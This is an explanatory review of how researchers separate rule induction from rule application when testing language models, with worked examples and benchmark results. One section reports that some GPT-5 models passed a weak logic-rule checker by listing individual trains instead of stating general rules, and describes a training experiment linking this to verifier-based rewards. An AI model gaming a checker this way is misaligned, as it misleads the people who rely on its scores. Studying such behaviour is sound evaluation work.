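# Testing rule induction and rule application separately in large language models

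## Why a correct answer does not show that the rule was found

Inductive reasoning is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. Psychologists have tested it in people since at least the 1960s, and researchers now test it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In the usual test, the model receives a few inputs with their outputs, all of which follow one hidden rule. It then has to produce the output for a new input, and the tester marks its answer right or wrong.

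*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a set of computer-generated puzzles, gives an example in which a list of three numbers [A,B,C] becomes [B+C,B+C,C]. This mapping is the rule, and it fixes the output for every list, including lists the model never sees. The model sees input-output pairs, called demonstrations, such as [3,3,7] → [10,10,7] and [1,5,2] → [7,7,2]. It is then given a new list, [3,4,7], called the test input. Solving the problem by the rule takes two stages. Rule induction means inferring the mapping from the demonstrations. Rule application means working out the output from a rule the model already has. Here, 4+7 is 11, so the answer is [11,11,7].

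A solver can reach the correct answer without finding the rule. The test input differs from the input of the demonstration [3,3,7] → [10,10,7] only in its middle number, which is one higher. The solver guesses that the repeated number in the output also goes up by one, and writes [11,11,7]. Li and colleagues call this neighbour-based reasoning, as opposed to rule-based reasoning, and their experiments suggest that models rely on it heavily. A solver can also reach the correct answer with a wrong rule. "Add C to the larger of A and B, write the sum twice, then write C" fits both demonstrations and gives [11,11,7]. It is an unintended rule, one that fits the demonstrations but is not the one the designer had in mind. Given the test input [4,3,7], both solvers would wrongly answer [11,11,7] again. The correct output is [10,10,7], because the intended rule does not use the first number.

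People also can answer correctly either by learning a rule or by relying on remembered examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an experiment in which McDaniel and colleagues trained participants to predict one number from another. The true relation was V-shaped, and the training examples all lay near the point of the V, so participants saw only low outputs. Everyone predicted accurately on new inputs inside the training range, so a test confined to that range would not have shown who had learned the rule. On inputs further out, some participants predicted higher and higher outputs, following the V, while others stayed within the range of outputs they had already seen. Psychologists call the first group rule learners and the second group, who relied on remembered examples, exemplar learners.

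### Four outcomes behind one score

On the problem above, a solver can answer correctly or incorrectly whether or not it has found the rule.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule found** | Infers [B+C,B+C,C], adds 4 and 7, writes [11,11,7] | Infers [B+C,B+C,C], adds 4 and 7 as 12, writes [12,12,7] |
| **Rule not found** | Adjusts the neighbour [3,3,7] → [10,10,7], writes [11,11,7] | Takes the rule to be [A+C,B+C,C], writes [10,11,7] |

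A score based on answers adds up the left-hand column and ignores the rows. In probabilities:

P(answer right) = P(rule) × P(right given rule) + P(no rule) × P(right given no rule)

Here P(rule) is the chance that the model finds the rule, and P(right given rule) is the chance that it answers correctly when it has found the rule. The equation holds for any solver, since a solver that answers correctly has either found the rule or not.

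Take two imaginary models, X and Y. Model X finds the rule 90% of the time, applies it correctly 75% of the time, and is right 25% of the time when it has no rule. Its score is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Model Y finds the rule only 40% of the time but then never slips, and its guesses succeed half the time, so its score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Over 1,000 problems the two come out like this:

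| | Rule found, answer right | Rule found, answer wrong | No rule, answer right | No rule, answer wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 675 | 225 | 25 | 75 | 70% |
| Model Y | 400 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 70% |

About 96% of X's correct answers come from applying the rule, against 57% of Y's. The difference is even larger among the failures, where X had the right rule in 225 of its 300 and Y in none. If a calculator applied the rules without mistakes, X's score would rise to 92.5% and Y's would not change. If the tester chose inputs on which guessing without the rule always fails, X's score would drop slightly, to 67.5%, and Y's would fall to 40%.

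Without further information, a score of 70% is compatible with any rate of rule-finding. A model that never finds the rule can score 70% if its shortcuts work 70% of the time, and so can a model that always finds the rule but misapplies it 30% of the time. The score does set a lower bound on P(rule) when shortcuts never work. The second half of the equation is then zero, so a model that scores 70% must have found the rule on at least 70% of the problems.

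### Answer, rule and application accuracy

Testing rule induction separately from rule application takes more than one measurement. Answer accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly when given only the demonstrations, however it reaches those answers. Rule accuracy is the share of problems for which the model produces a rule that a judge accepts as correct. Application accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly when given the rule.

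Answer accuracy estimates the left side of the equation, rule accuracy estimates P(rule), and application accuracy estimates P(right given rule). The success rate without the rule is then answer accuracy minus the product of rule accuracy and application accuracy, all divided by the share of problems on which the model did not find the rule. For X this is (0.70 − 0.675) / 0.1, which gives back the 25%.

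However, a small error in application accuracy can greatly change the result of the subtraction. If a tester measured X's application accuracy as 70% instead of 75%, the estimate of its success without the rule would rise from 25% to 70%. An error of that size could easily arise, because application accuracy covers all problems, whereas P(right given rule) covers only those on which the model found the rule, which are probably easier. Rule accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for P(rule), since a model might write out one rule and answer by some other means.

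A correct rule can be written in more than one way. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the number sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, …, for which both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) are correct formulas. They agree at every position, so they express the same mapping, and a fair judge has to accept both. The rule about the larger of A and B, however, expresses a different mapping from the intended rule, because the two agree on the two demonstrations and the test input but give different answers for [4,3,7].

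### Two meanings of "deduction"

Much of the literature calls the stages "induction" and "deduction", but authors disagree on what "deduction" covers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) sets out the distinction used in logic, where the conclusion of a deductive argument follows necessarily from its premises, while an inductive conclusion is at most probable. Applying a supplied rule is deduction in this sense. For example, given the rule [B+C,B+C,C] and the input [3,4,7], the output must be [11,11,7].

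In one task from *Inductive or Deductive?*, by Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), the rule is the number base used for addition. To test deduction, they tell the model the base and ask for a sum, without giving examples. To test induction, they show it sums such as 76+76=174, which is correct in base 8, and leave it to work out the base. They object to measuring induction by the answers a model gives after seeing examples, because a model that recognises base 8 may still score low if it makes mistakes in the addition, such as forgetting to carry.

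Li and colleagues use "deduction" for the step from demonstrations to a new answer. They test it by giving the model demonstrations and a test input but no rule, so a model that gets [11,11,7] by adjusting a neighbour has made a correct deduction in their sense. Cheng and colleagues, who use the word differently, conclude that models are comparatively weak at deduction, while Li and colleagues conclude that models often deduce correctly without a correct rule. Both conclusions could be true of the same model, despite seeming to conflict, because the first is about application accuracy and the second is about answer accuracy.

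*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) uses a third scheme, which also applies the word "induction" to a different task. It calls a task deductive when the model receives the instruction "apply y = 5x + 3" and the input −3, and inductive when the model sees pairs such as 5 → 28 and has to answer for a new input. Writing out the formula that explains the pairs is abductive, from the philosophers' term for inferring the best explanation. The paper acknowledges that philosophers disagree over where induction ends and abduction begins, and that other researchers call similar procedures inductive.

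| Authors | Applying a supplied rule | Answering from demonstrations | Producing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Deduction | A mixture of induction and deduction | Induction |
| Li and colleagues | No separate task | Deduction | Induction |
| Liu and colleagues | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |

A reader who sees a claim about a model's "deductive ability" therefore has to check whether the prompt stated the rule.

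### Origins in psychology

The concern about inferring ability from a score long predates language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with cases from human development. Babies drop their toys, which could suggest that they know nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as though it surprised them. Firestone interprets this as evidence that babies know unsupported objects fall but have poor control of their hands.

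A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They complain that researchers who study language models apply this distinction between performance and ability almost exclusively to successes, and readily take a failure as proof that the ability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against inferring ability from success or a lack of ability from failure, and lists prompt format and output limits among the things that can lower a model's score.

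Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about this problem. It concerns puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do unreliably without a program to help. The two groups disagree about which row of the four-outcome table the wrong answers belong in, and more answer scores of the same kind could not settle the disagreement.

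Counting is part of what a test of rule application is meant to measure, but it is a side issue in a test of induction. This is one reason to measure the two stages separately instead of treating application errors as noise in the measurement of some deeper ability.

Psychologists had tried to separate the parts of such tasks by giving people half of the solution. *Learning set formation and transfer in concept learning* (Miller, 1971) followed up a 1965 experiment by Haygood and Bourne. Sixty students were given a sheet of 81 figures that varied in shape, number, colour and border, and scraped off wax to see which figures belonged to a hidden concept. Each concept joined two attributes, such as "green" and "circle", by a logical connective. Some students knew the connective, some knew the attributes and some knew neither, and they had to find whatever they did not know. For "and/or" concepts,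 students needed an average of 8.8 choices when they knew the attributes, 14.0 when they knew the connective, and 21.0 when they knew neither.

Both halves of Miller's task belong to induction, so the experiment did not separate induction from application. It also showed a problem with Haygood and Bourne's method of supplying one part and testing the other. Miller noted that students had not fully learned the connectives from the written instructions, so even those who knew which connective applied were still learning how it worked. In 2015, Loesche and colleagues came closer to the modern question by teaching people the rules of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test made of abstract shapes, before testing them.

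Neural network researchers took up the contrast between rules and remembered examples in the 2020s. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tended to generalize by similarity when using examples in the prompt and by rules when using what they had learned in training. Large models already trained on language leaned more towards rules when generalizing from the prompt. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that transformers did addition by relying on similar sums from their training, so they could not extend it to longer numbers.

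Most tests of language models nevertheless continued to score answers. Mondorf and Plank complained in 2024 that evaluations focused mainly on accuracy and neglected how models reach their conclusions. Li and colleagues observed that most earlier work on induction had set a single task, either stating the rule or answering a new case, so nobody could compare the two stages on the same problems. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that most benchmarks still compared a model's answer with a reference answer. In some of these benchmarks the required answer is itself a program, so the score is closer to rule accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues found that answer scores on visual puzzles could overstate or understate a model's grasp of the intended rules, depending on whether it received the puzzles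 as text or as images.

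## Choosing problems and checks that accept only a general rule

The demonstrations have to single out one rule before a tester can mark a model's rule right or wrong. If two rules fit them equally well, a model that finds the unintended rule has reasoned as well as one that finds the intended rule. The tester also needs a check that rejects any answer that isn't a general rule, even if the answer reproduces every demonstration.

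### What one demonstration can fix

How much a demonstration reveals depends on which rules the tester permits. Take the sum 76+76=174 from the arithmetic task of Cheng and colleagues, and suppose that the rule must be addition in some number base b. In base b, 76 means 7b+6 and 174 means b²+7b+4, so the sum is correct only if

2(7b + 6) = b² + 7b + 4

This simplifies to (b − 8)(b + 1) = 0. A base cannot be negative, so b is 8. In decimal, the sum is 62 + 62 = 124, which is 174 in base 8 because 64 + 56 + 4 = 124. This one line therefore determines the output for every other pair of numbers.

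A different sum might narrow down the base much less. For example, 12+13=25 is correct in every base from 6 upwards, because no digit carries. A problem that used only sums like this would have many right answers.

Now suppose that the rule can be any function that turns two strings of digits into a third. "Always write 174" and "add the numbers as decimals, then add 22" both fit the demonstration, the second because 152+22=174. For 12+13, the first gives 174 and the second gives 47, while addition in base 8 gives 25. If there are N possible inputs and M possible outputs, there are Mᴺ possible functions, and n demonstrations on different inputs leave Mᴺ⁻ⁿ of them. For any input that the solver has not seen, equally many of the remaining functions give each of the M outputs, so the demonstrations give no information about the correct output, however large n is.

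Learning theorists call the set of permitted rules the hypothesis space. A rule is identifiable when it is the only one in that space that fits the demonstrations, so identifiability depends on both the demonstrations and the space. Cheng and colleagues write that they chose tasks for which only one function fits the data. This is true of their addition problems because they state in the prompt that the task is to add two numbers in an unknown base.

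A tester can also allow a wide range of rules and ask for the simplest one that fits. With a single demonstration this may pick the wrong rule, since "always write 174" is simpler than addition in base 8. It works better with more demonstrations. Adding the sum 12+13=25, for example, rules out both "always write 174" and "add 22 to the decimal sum". A rule based on decimal addition could still fit with an exception, such as "add 22 only if the decimal sum is over 100", but further sums would require more exceptions, while "add in base 8" would stay the same length. Simplicity also depends on the language in which the solver states the rule, since addition in base 8 takes longer to describe in a language that has no word for number bases.

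### Making the rule identifiable and new

The rule should also be new to the model, which may otherwise recall it from training instead of inferring it. This requirement is separate from identifiability, because a newly generated puzzle can still be ambiguous.

One way to guarantee identifiability is to draw all the rules from a narrow family that mathematicians have already studied. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that rewrite strings of letters. In its simplest family, each letter's output depends only on that letter and the k−1 letters before it. One such rule, for k=2 and the letters a and b, turns a into b whenever it comes right after b. Earlier proofs showed that the outputs for all strings of up to k letters are enough to identify any rule in this family. For this example, six demonstrations are enough: a→a, b→b, aa→aa, ab→ab, ba→bb and bb→bb. The prompt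 must also name the family, the value of k and the alphabet, because the proofs assume that the learner knows them. A program draws the rules at random, so the tester can replace the problems whenever they become familiar.

Each rule in these families has a unique shortest description in a fixed notation. Hua and colleagues compare the model's description with it piece by piece, and separately check whether the model's description reproduces the demonstrations. They point out that a model could pass the second check by turning every demonstration into a separate rule. The piece-by-piece comparison catches this, but it also penalises some correct descriptions. If a model replaces one rule about the letters "ab" with separate rules for "aab", "bab" and "cab", none of the three counts as a match. On problems with four letters, k=4 and three pieces to find, o3-mini, the best of the models tested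 in early 2025, found 73% of the pieces in the simplest family, but its full description reproduced the demonstrations in only one problem out of ten.

Another approach is to change one attribute at a time, as in a controlled experiment. In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) use a generator of logic problems about trains to build a benchmark called SLR-Bench. Each train has one or more cars with attributes such as colour, length and type of wall. The generator draws a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car", then creates trains and labels them eastbound or westbound by that rule. The model is given the labelled trains and has to write the rule as a line of logic. On the five easiest of the 20 levels, the trains come in near-identical pairs that differ only in what matters to the rule. For example, if both trains in a pair have one red car with a railing, and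 the eastbound car is long while the westbound car is short, colour and wall type cannot explain the labels.

Such a pair shows which attribute matters but may still fit more than one rule. For example, "has a long car" and "has no short car" both fit the pair above, but they classify a train with one car of each length differently. Pairing also makes the problem easier, because the model only has to spot the difference. From the sixth level upwards, the generator draws the trains at random, so they differ in many irrelevant ways, and it relies on using more trains to exclude unintended rules.

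The names in a problem can reveal the rule. If the demonstrations concern relations called "parent" and "grandparent", a model can write the rule from memory without using the demonstrations. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) therefore renames the relations in logic problems, to distinguish inference from matching on familiar names. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026), a benchmark in which properties and relations have only letters for names, also tested 30 problems with the letters replaced by invented words such as "Blorp" and "Wump". Google's Gemini 3 solved two fewer problems than before and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved two more, so neither seems to have depended much on the letters. Renaming removes hints, but the model may still already know the rule.

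A tester can also keep a familiar task and change one of its conventions, an approach that *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) made widely known. Wu and colleagues asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as in base 10, and checked separately that the models understood each base by asking which number comes next. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of the time, performed consistently worse on the 11 altered tasks.

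Altering a convention is useful because habit and calculation then give different answers. In base 9, 75+48 is 134, but a model that falls back on ordinary addition writes 123. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses this sum and describes wrong solutions in which the stated base is 9 but the addition is done in base 10, so a model's statement about which rule it is using is not enough to show that it applied that rule.

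Wu and colleagues told the models which convention to use, so their addition task tests rule application. To test induction, Cheng and colleagues withheld the convention for addition, for sentences in an unusual word order, and for maps with rotated compass directions. These rules are only partly new. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and Wu and colleagues included bases 9 and 11 because they are rarer.

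### Lists that pass as rules

Making a problem's rule identifiable helps little if the check also accepts outputs that are not rules. In April 2026, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found this problem in SLR-Bench, in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The benchmark's original check runs the model's output as a logic program and tests whether it labels every train in the problem correctly. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, but the check does not enforce this.

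The simplest example has two trains. Train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes the check, but so does "train 0 is eastbound", because the program treats every unlisted train as westbound. The second output contains no information about any other train. In one problem GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed ten eastbound trains by name. In another, GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule, with a variable standing for any train, but its condition was that the train contained one of a list of particular cars. This still lists individual trains, identifying them by their cars instead of their names, and a check on the form of the output could easily miss it.

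To find out whether an output relies on the names of particular trains or cars, the tester can check it twice. After the first check, the tester renames all the trains and cars, for example from "train0" to "t1", and leaves colours, lengths and other attributes alone. The problem is logically unchanged, so a rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list of train names no longer refers to anything. An output that passes the first check and fails the second must depend on the names. The tester does not need to see the model's reasoning or internal workings, or ask it anything further.

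Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty. The table gives the number of name-dependent outputs, meaning those that passed only under the original names. The last two columns compare the hard-tier scores that the two checks would give. The final column adds the name-dependent outputs to the score after renaming.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tier, after renaming | Hard tier, original check |
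|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini (medium) | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini (low) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% | 5% |

The original check reverses the ranking of the GPT-5 models on hard problems. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, scores highest at 77%, although it found a rule that still worked after renaming in only 3% of cases. GPT-5 scores below both smaller models when GPT-5-mini runs at high effort, although it scores highest after renaming.

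The error also grows with difficulty and with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. For GPT-5-mini, the number of name-dependent outputs rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (although the tier counts for high effort add up to 83). Its hard-tier score after renaming also rose, from 8% to 23% to 44%. A tester who used only the original check would correctly conclude that more effort helped, but would overestimate the improvement.

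The older OpenAI models in the comparison, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, produced no such outputs, and neither did the chat version of GPT-5 or three Mistral models. Each of these models scored the same on the weak check as on the strong one. A tester who had validated the weak check on GPT-4o would have found nothing wrong with it, and would then have mismeasured GPT-5-nano badly. Checks therefore need validating again on each new generation of models.

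Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward whenever an automatic check accepts its output. Their comparison between models only partly supports this, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models that did have this training produced no name-dependent outputs. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, rewarding one copy through the original check and the other through the check with renaming. They scored both copies on both checks throughout, on a scale up to 10. The first copy's two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. The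 second copy's gap stayed near zero.

The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of problem, but it gives testers a reason to use a stricter check than the one a model trained against, because the model's score on its training check is poor evidence of induction. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a record of a check's verdicts cannot reveal which of the accepted outputs are wrong. The check returns the same verdicts whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong, so no analysis of the verdicts can tell the two cases apart. The tester therefore needs a second check, a sample of outputs marked by hand, or some other outside evidence, rather than more data from the same check. The same applies to code, where Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that ordinary test suites accept some wrong programs every time.

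Renaming catches only outputs that depend on names, because the renamed trains keep all their attributes. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its cars, starting with "one red car and two long blue cars, or a short green car followed by a white one". This output would pass both checks even though it is little more than a list. The scores after renaming in the table could therefore include some outputs that fit only the given trains.

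### Formulas that fit only the given worlds

INDUCTION measures how often this happens. Each problem consists of several small worlds, each with 5 to 12 objects. Objects can have two properties, P and Q, and can stand in two relations, R and S. Some objects are labeled positive, and the model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. The intended rule is a hidden formula, which Batzoglou calls the planted formula, for example "everything that x is related to by R is itself related to something by S".

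The benchmark has three regimes, which differ in the evidence they provide:

- Under full observation, the model sees every fact about 4 to 10 worlds, and its formula must reproduce all the labels.
- In the contrastive regime, it sees seven or eight "yes" worlds, whose labels the formula must reproduce, and two or three "no" worlds, whose labels it must not reproduce exactly.
- In the regime called existential completion, it sees three worlds in which a fifth of the facts about one or both relations are missing. A formula counts as valid if, for each world, there is some way of filling in the missing facts that makes it fit.

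Batzoglou took several steps to exclude unintended rules. For full observation, a program keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas, including simple ones and slight alterations of the planted ones. It accepts a new world only if it rules out at least one remaining rival. It then discards the problem if a single property or relation, a part of the planted formula, or any formula without "every" or "some" fits all the worlds. In the contrastive regime, the program deliberately leaves two to four rivals that fit the "yes" worlds, then builds "no" worlds that rule them out. Batzoglou acknowledges that many formulas can still fit, and that the planted one may not be the shortest.

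Batzoglou tested whether a fitting formula captured the planted rule by generating new worlds for each problem, labelling them with the planted formula and running the model's formula on them. The results depended heavily on the length of the model's formula. The table shows the share of new worlds in which the formula got every label right, separately for formulas at most one symbol longer than the planted one ("compact") and for all longer ones. For the contrastive regime, the new worlds are "yes" worlds.

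| Model | Full observation: problems solved | Compact, new worlds | Longer, new worlds | Contrastive: problems solved | Compact, new worlds | Longer, new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% | 78.0% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 88.7% | 15.9% | 82.5% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 92.6% | 24.8% | 79.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 93.6% | 56.9% | 78.5% | 14.8% | 1.4% |

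Under full observation, compact formulas usually held in new worlds, while longer ones usually failed. Many of the longer ones handled the given worlds case by case, like the imaginary description of trains above. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same share of problems. But if solutions more than 25 symbols longer than the planted formula are not counted, GPT-5.2's share drops to 19.5% and GPT-5.4's only to 32.0%. More than half of GPT-5.2's solutions exceeded that limit, above which Batzoglou calls a formula bloated.

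Problem difficulty does not account for this pattern. Hard problems could both lead models to write long formulas and make any formula less likely to hold in new worlds, so Batzoglou compared different models' solutions to the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the planted formula. Compact solutions were right in 86.9% of new worlds and bloated ones in 12.5%.

The contrastive results are harder to interpret. Models solved about 80% of the problems, yet even their compact formulas were right in fewer than one new world in six. A formula needs to get only one label wrong to satisfy a "no" world, so many short formulas qualify. A model that found one of them had solved the problem as set. It failed on new worlds because its rule differed from the designer's, and the evidence gave it little reason to choose the designer's rule. New cases are a fair test of induction only when the original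 cases identify the rule, at least for a solver who prefers short formulas. The full-observation problems seem to come close to meeting this condition, unlike the contrastive ones.

Missing facts loosen the test in a different way, because a formula passes if any way of filling them in makes it work. Problems with missing facts therefore demanded the least of a formula, and they also had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 found valid formulas for 93.5% of them but stayed within 25 symbols of the planted formula in only 64.0%. A general-purpose search program solved all of the problems with missing facts, compared with 48.8% of the full-observation problems.

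### What each choice costs

A designer who permits only a narrow family of rules can guarantee that the examples fit only one rule, but has to tell the model what the family is, which gives away part of the solution. A model told that 76+76=174 is a sum in an unknown base can find the base from the last column: 6+6 is twelve, the digit shown is 4, and 12−4=8. A perfect score on such problems is evidence that the model can pick a rule from a short list. If the designer keeps the family secret, the model has more to infer, but some unintended rules become reasonable answers.

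More demonstrations exclude more unintended rules, but they also make the prompt longer and harder to process. Hua and colleagues found that models reproduced the demonstrations less often as their number grew. Repeating the same demonstrations to reach the same length caused a smaller drop, so length was not the main cause. With more demonstrations, a model also has more cases to satisfy, which probably explains some of the drop. The study tested models from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A designer can limit the problem by choosing a few demonstrations that each eliminate many unintended rules, as a sum with a carry does, but this requires listing those rules beforehand.

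Designers also decide whether a model may try again after an error. Benterki and colleagues found that three recent models solved every problem in a set of 30 standard logic problems, taking 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average. A program tested each attempt and reported its errors, so the result measures the model and the feedback together. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) uses a search program on INDUCTION's full-observation problems. The program edits the formulas a model proposes and sometimes solves a problem before the model has proposed anything. Such combinations help find rules, but to measure a model's own induction, the tester needs to record the first attempt separately.

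Finally, the designer has to choose a check. The table shows how five possible checks, each used alone, would treat four kinds of output.

| Output | Fits the given cases | Fits them after renaming | Fits new cases | Is short enough | Matches the text of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the given cases by name | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Depends on the number of cases | Rejected |
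| Long description of the given cases by their attributes | Accepted | Accepted | Usually rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Short unintended rule | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected if the new cases tell the rules apart | Accepted | Rejected |
| Intended rule in different words | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted unless long-winded | Rejected |

Comparing texts is the strictest check and the least fair, since it rejects correct rules that are worded differently. A length limit is easy to apply, but the designer has to choose it, and it rejects some long formulas that hold in new worlds. Testing the rule on new cases is the most direct way to check whether it is general. This works only if the designer knows the intended rule well enough to label the cases, includes cases on which likely unintended rules give different answers, and has an interpreter that can apply the model's stated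 rule to an input. If the model writes its rule in logic or code, a computer can apply it exactly, but a rule in ordinary words needs a person or another language model to apply it, and either may make mistakes.

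## Testing induction alone by letting a program apply the rule

A tester can measure induction without counting errors in applying the rule by asking the model only for a rule and letting a program apply it to the test inputs. The program has no access to the demonstrations, so it can produce the right outputs only if the rule contains enough information. The tester therefore credits the score to the rule. Cheng and colleagues' SolverLearner method measures induction this way. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already done so in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, on four sets of problems with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

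### Proposing, selecting and refining rules

One of their problems includes the demonstration [9,7,1,8,2,3] → [7,1,8], which fits the rule "remove the first element and the last two elements". The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model reads the demonstrations and writes one or more candidate rules.
2. The interpreter runs each candidate on the inputs of the demonstrations. The candidate that reproduces the largest share of the outputs goes forward.
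3. If that candidate fails on any demonstration, the model receives the input, the expected output and the output that the rule gave. "Remove the first element", for example, gives [7,1,8,2,3] instead of [7,1,8]. The model then writes new candidates.
4. The cycle ends when a rule reproduces every demonstration or the rounds run out.
5. The interpreter runs the final rule on the test inputs. For [3,8,2,5,4], the rule above gives [8,2].

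Only the last step counts towards the score. For a problem with n test inputs, let

a = (test inputs for which the rule gives the right output) / n

Raw accuracy is the average of a over all problems. Task accuracy is the share of problems for which a = 1, meaning the solver got every test input right. Suppose there are two problems with ten test inputs each. A solver that gets seven right on both has a raw accuracy of 70% and a task accuracy of 0%. A solver that gets ten right on one and four on the other also has a raw accuracy of 70%, but its task accuracy is 50%. When a program applies the rule, task accuracy is an estimate of rule accuracy, because a correct general rule should work for every input.

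### Direct answers against rules

The four sets of problems involve different kinds of rule. In ACRE, the model has to work out which objects switch on a light. In MiniSCAN, it has to work out how to translate phrases from an invented language. If "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" triples the word before it, "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. The rules in List Functions change lists of numbers, and those in MiniARC change coloured 5×5 grids, which GPT-4 received as numbers. The table compares direct answering, where GPT-4 saw the demonstrations and wrote the output itself, with two versions of the rule procedure. Each cell gives raw accuracy, then task accuracy.

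| Problems (test inputs per problem) | Direct answers | One rule, no refinement | Five rules a round, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE (4) | 64.0% / 28.0% | 78.2% / 45.0% | 82.5% / 59.0% |
| MiniSCAN (10) | 61.7% / 0.0% | 77.0% / 46.0% | 93.3% / 85.0% |
| List Functions (8) | 65.1% / 39.6% | 51.6% / 42.4% | 71.2% / 61.2% |
| MiniARC (3) | 33.1% / 13.8% | 5.9% / 3.8% | 18.7% / 14.6% |

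On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 answered 61.7% of the test inputs correctly but did not get all ten right on any of the 100 problems. Qiu and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that GPT-4 reached some correct answers without the rule. However, careless use of the right rule would produce much the same gap. A solver with an independent 61.7% chance on each input gets all ten right with probability 0.617¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The 100 problems also reuse the examples of a single earlier experiment with different invented words, so one input that GPT-4 always got wrong could have brought task accuracy to zero. On List Functions, the same calculation gives a task accuracy of 0.651⁸, or about 3%, but GPT-4 scored 39.6%. Its correct answers there came largely from problems that it solved completely.

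The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On MiniARC, answering directly gave much higher raw accuracy than writing rules but slightly lower task accuracy, by one problem out of 130. GPT-3.5, an older model, had higher raw accuracy on List Functions when it answered directly (55.1% against 42.2%) but higher task accuracy when it wrote rules (35.6% against 27.6%). A wrong rule tends to fail on most of a problem's inputs, whereas a model that treats each input separately can get some right because they resemble a demonstration.

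Generating more candidate rules helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. GPT-4's single rule was right on 42.4% of the list problems. With five independent attempts at that rate, at least one would be right on 94% of problems, but five candidates without refinement reached only 52.4%. Most failures were therefore on problems where GPT-4 repeatedly missed the rule. Refinement did not always make it abandon a wrong rule either. In one case, it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2", which only adds an exception to the original wrong rule.

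The selection step can also choose a bad rule, because it uses only the demonstrations. On MiniSCAN, task accuracy after three rounds was 95% with one candidate per round and 85% with five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger pool let in rules that fitted the demonstrations but did not generalize. When several candidates fit every demonstration, only a new case can separate them. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a method that chooses such cases by estimating which input would best distinguish the candidate programs. On CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden programs, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model that chose its own inputs.

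### Giving the rules back to the model

Qiu and colleagues next asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had written, instead of having the program apply them. The rules stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from how they were applied.

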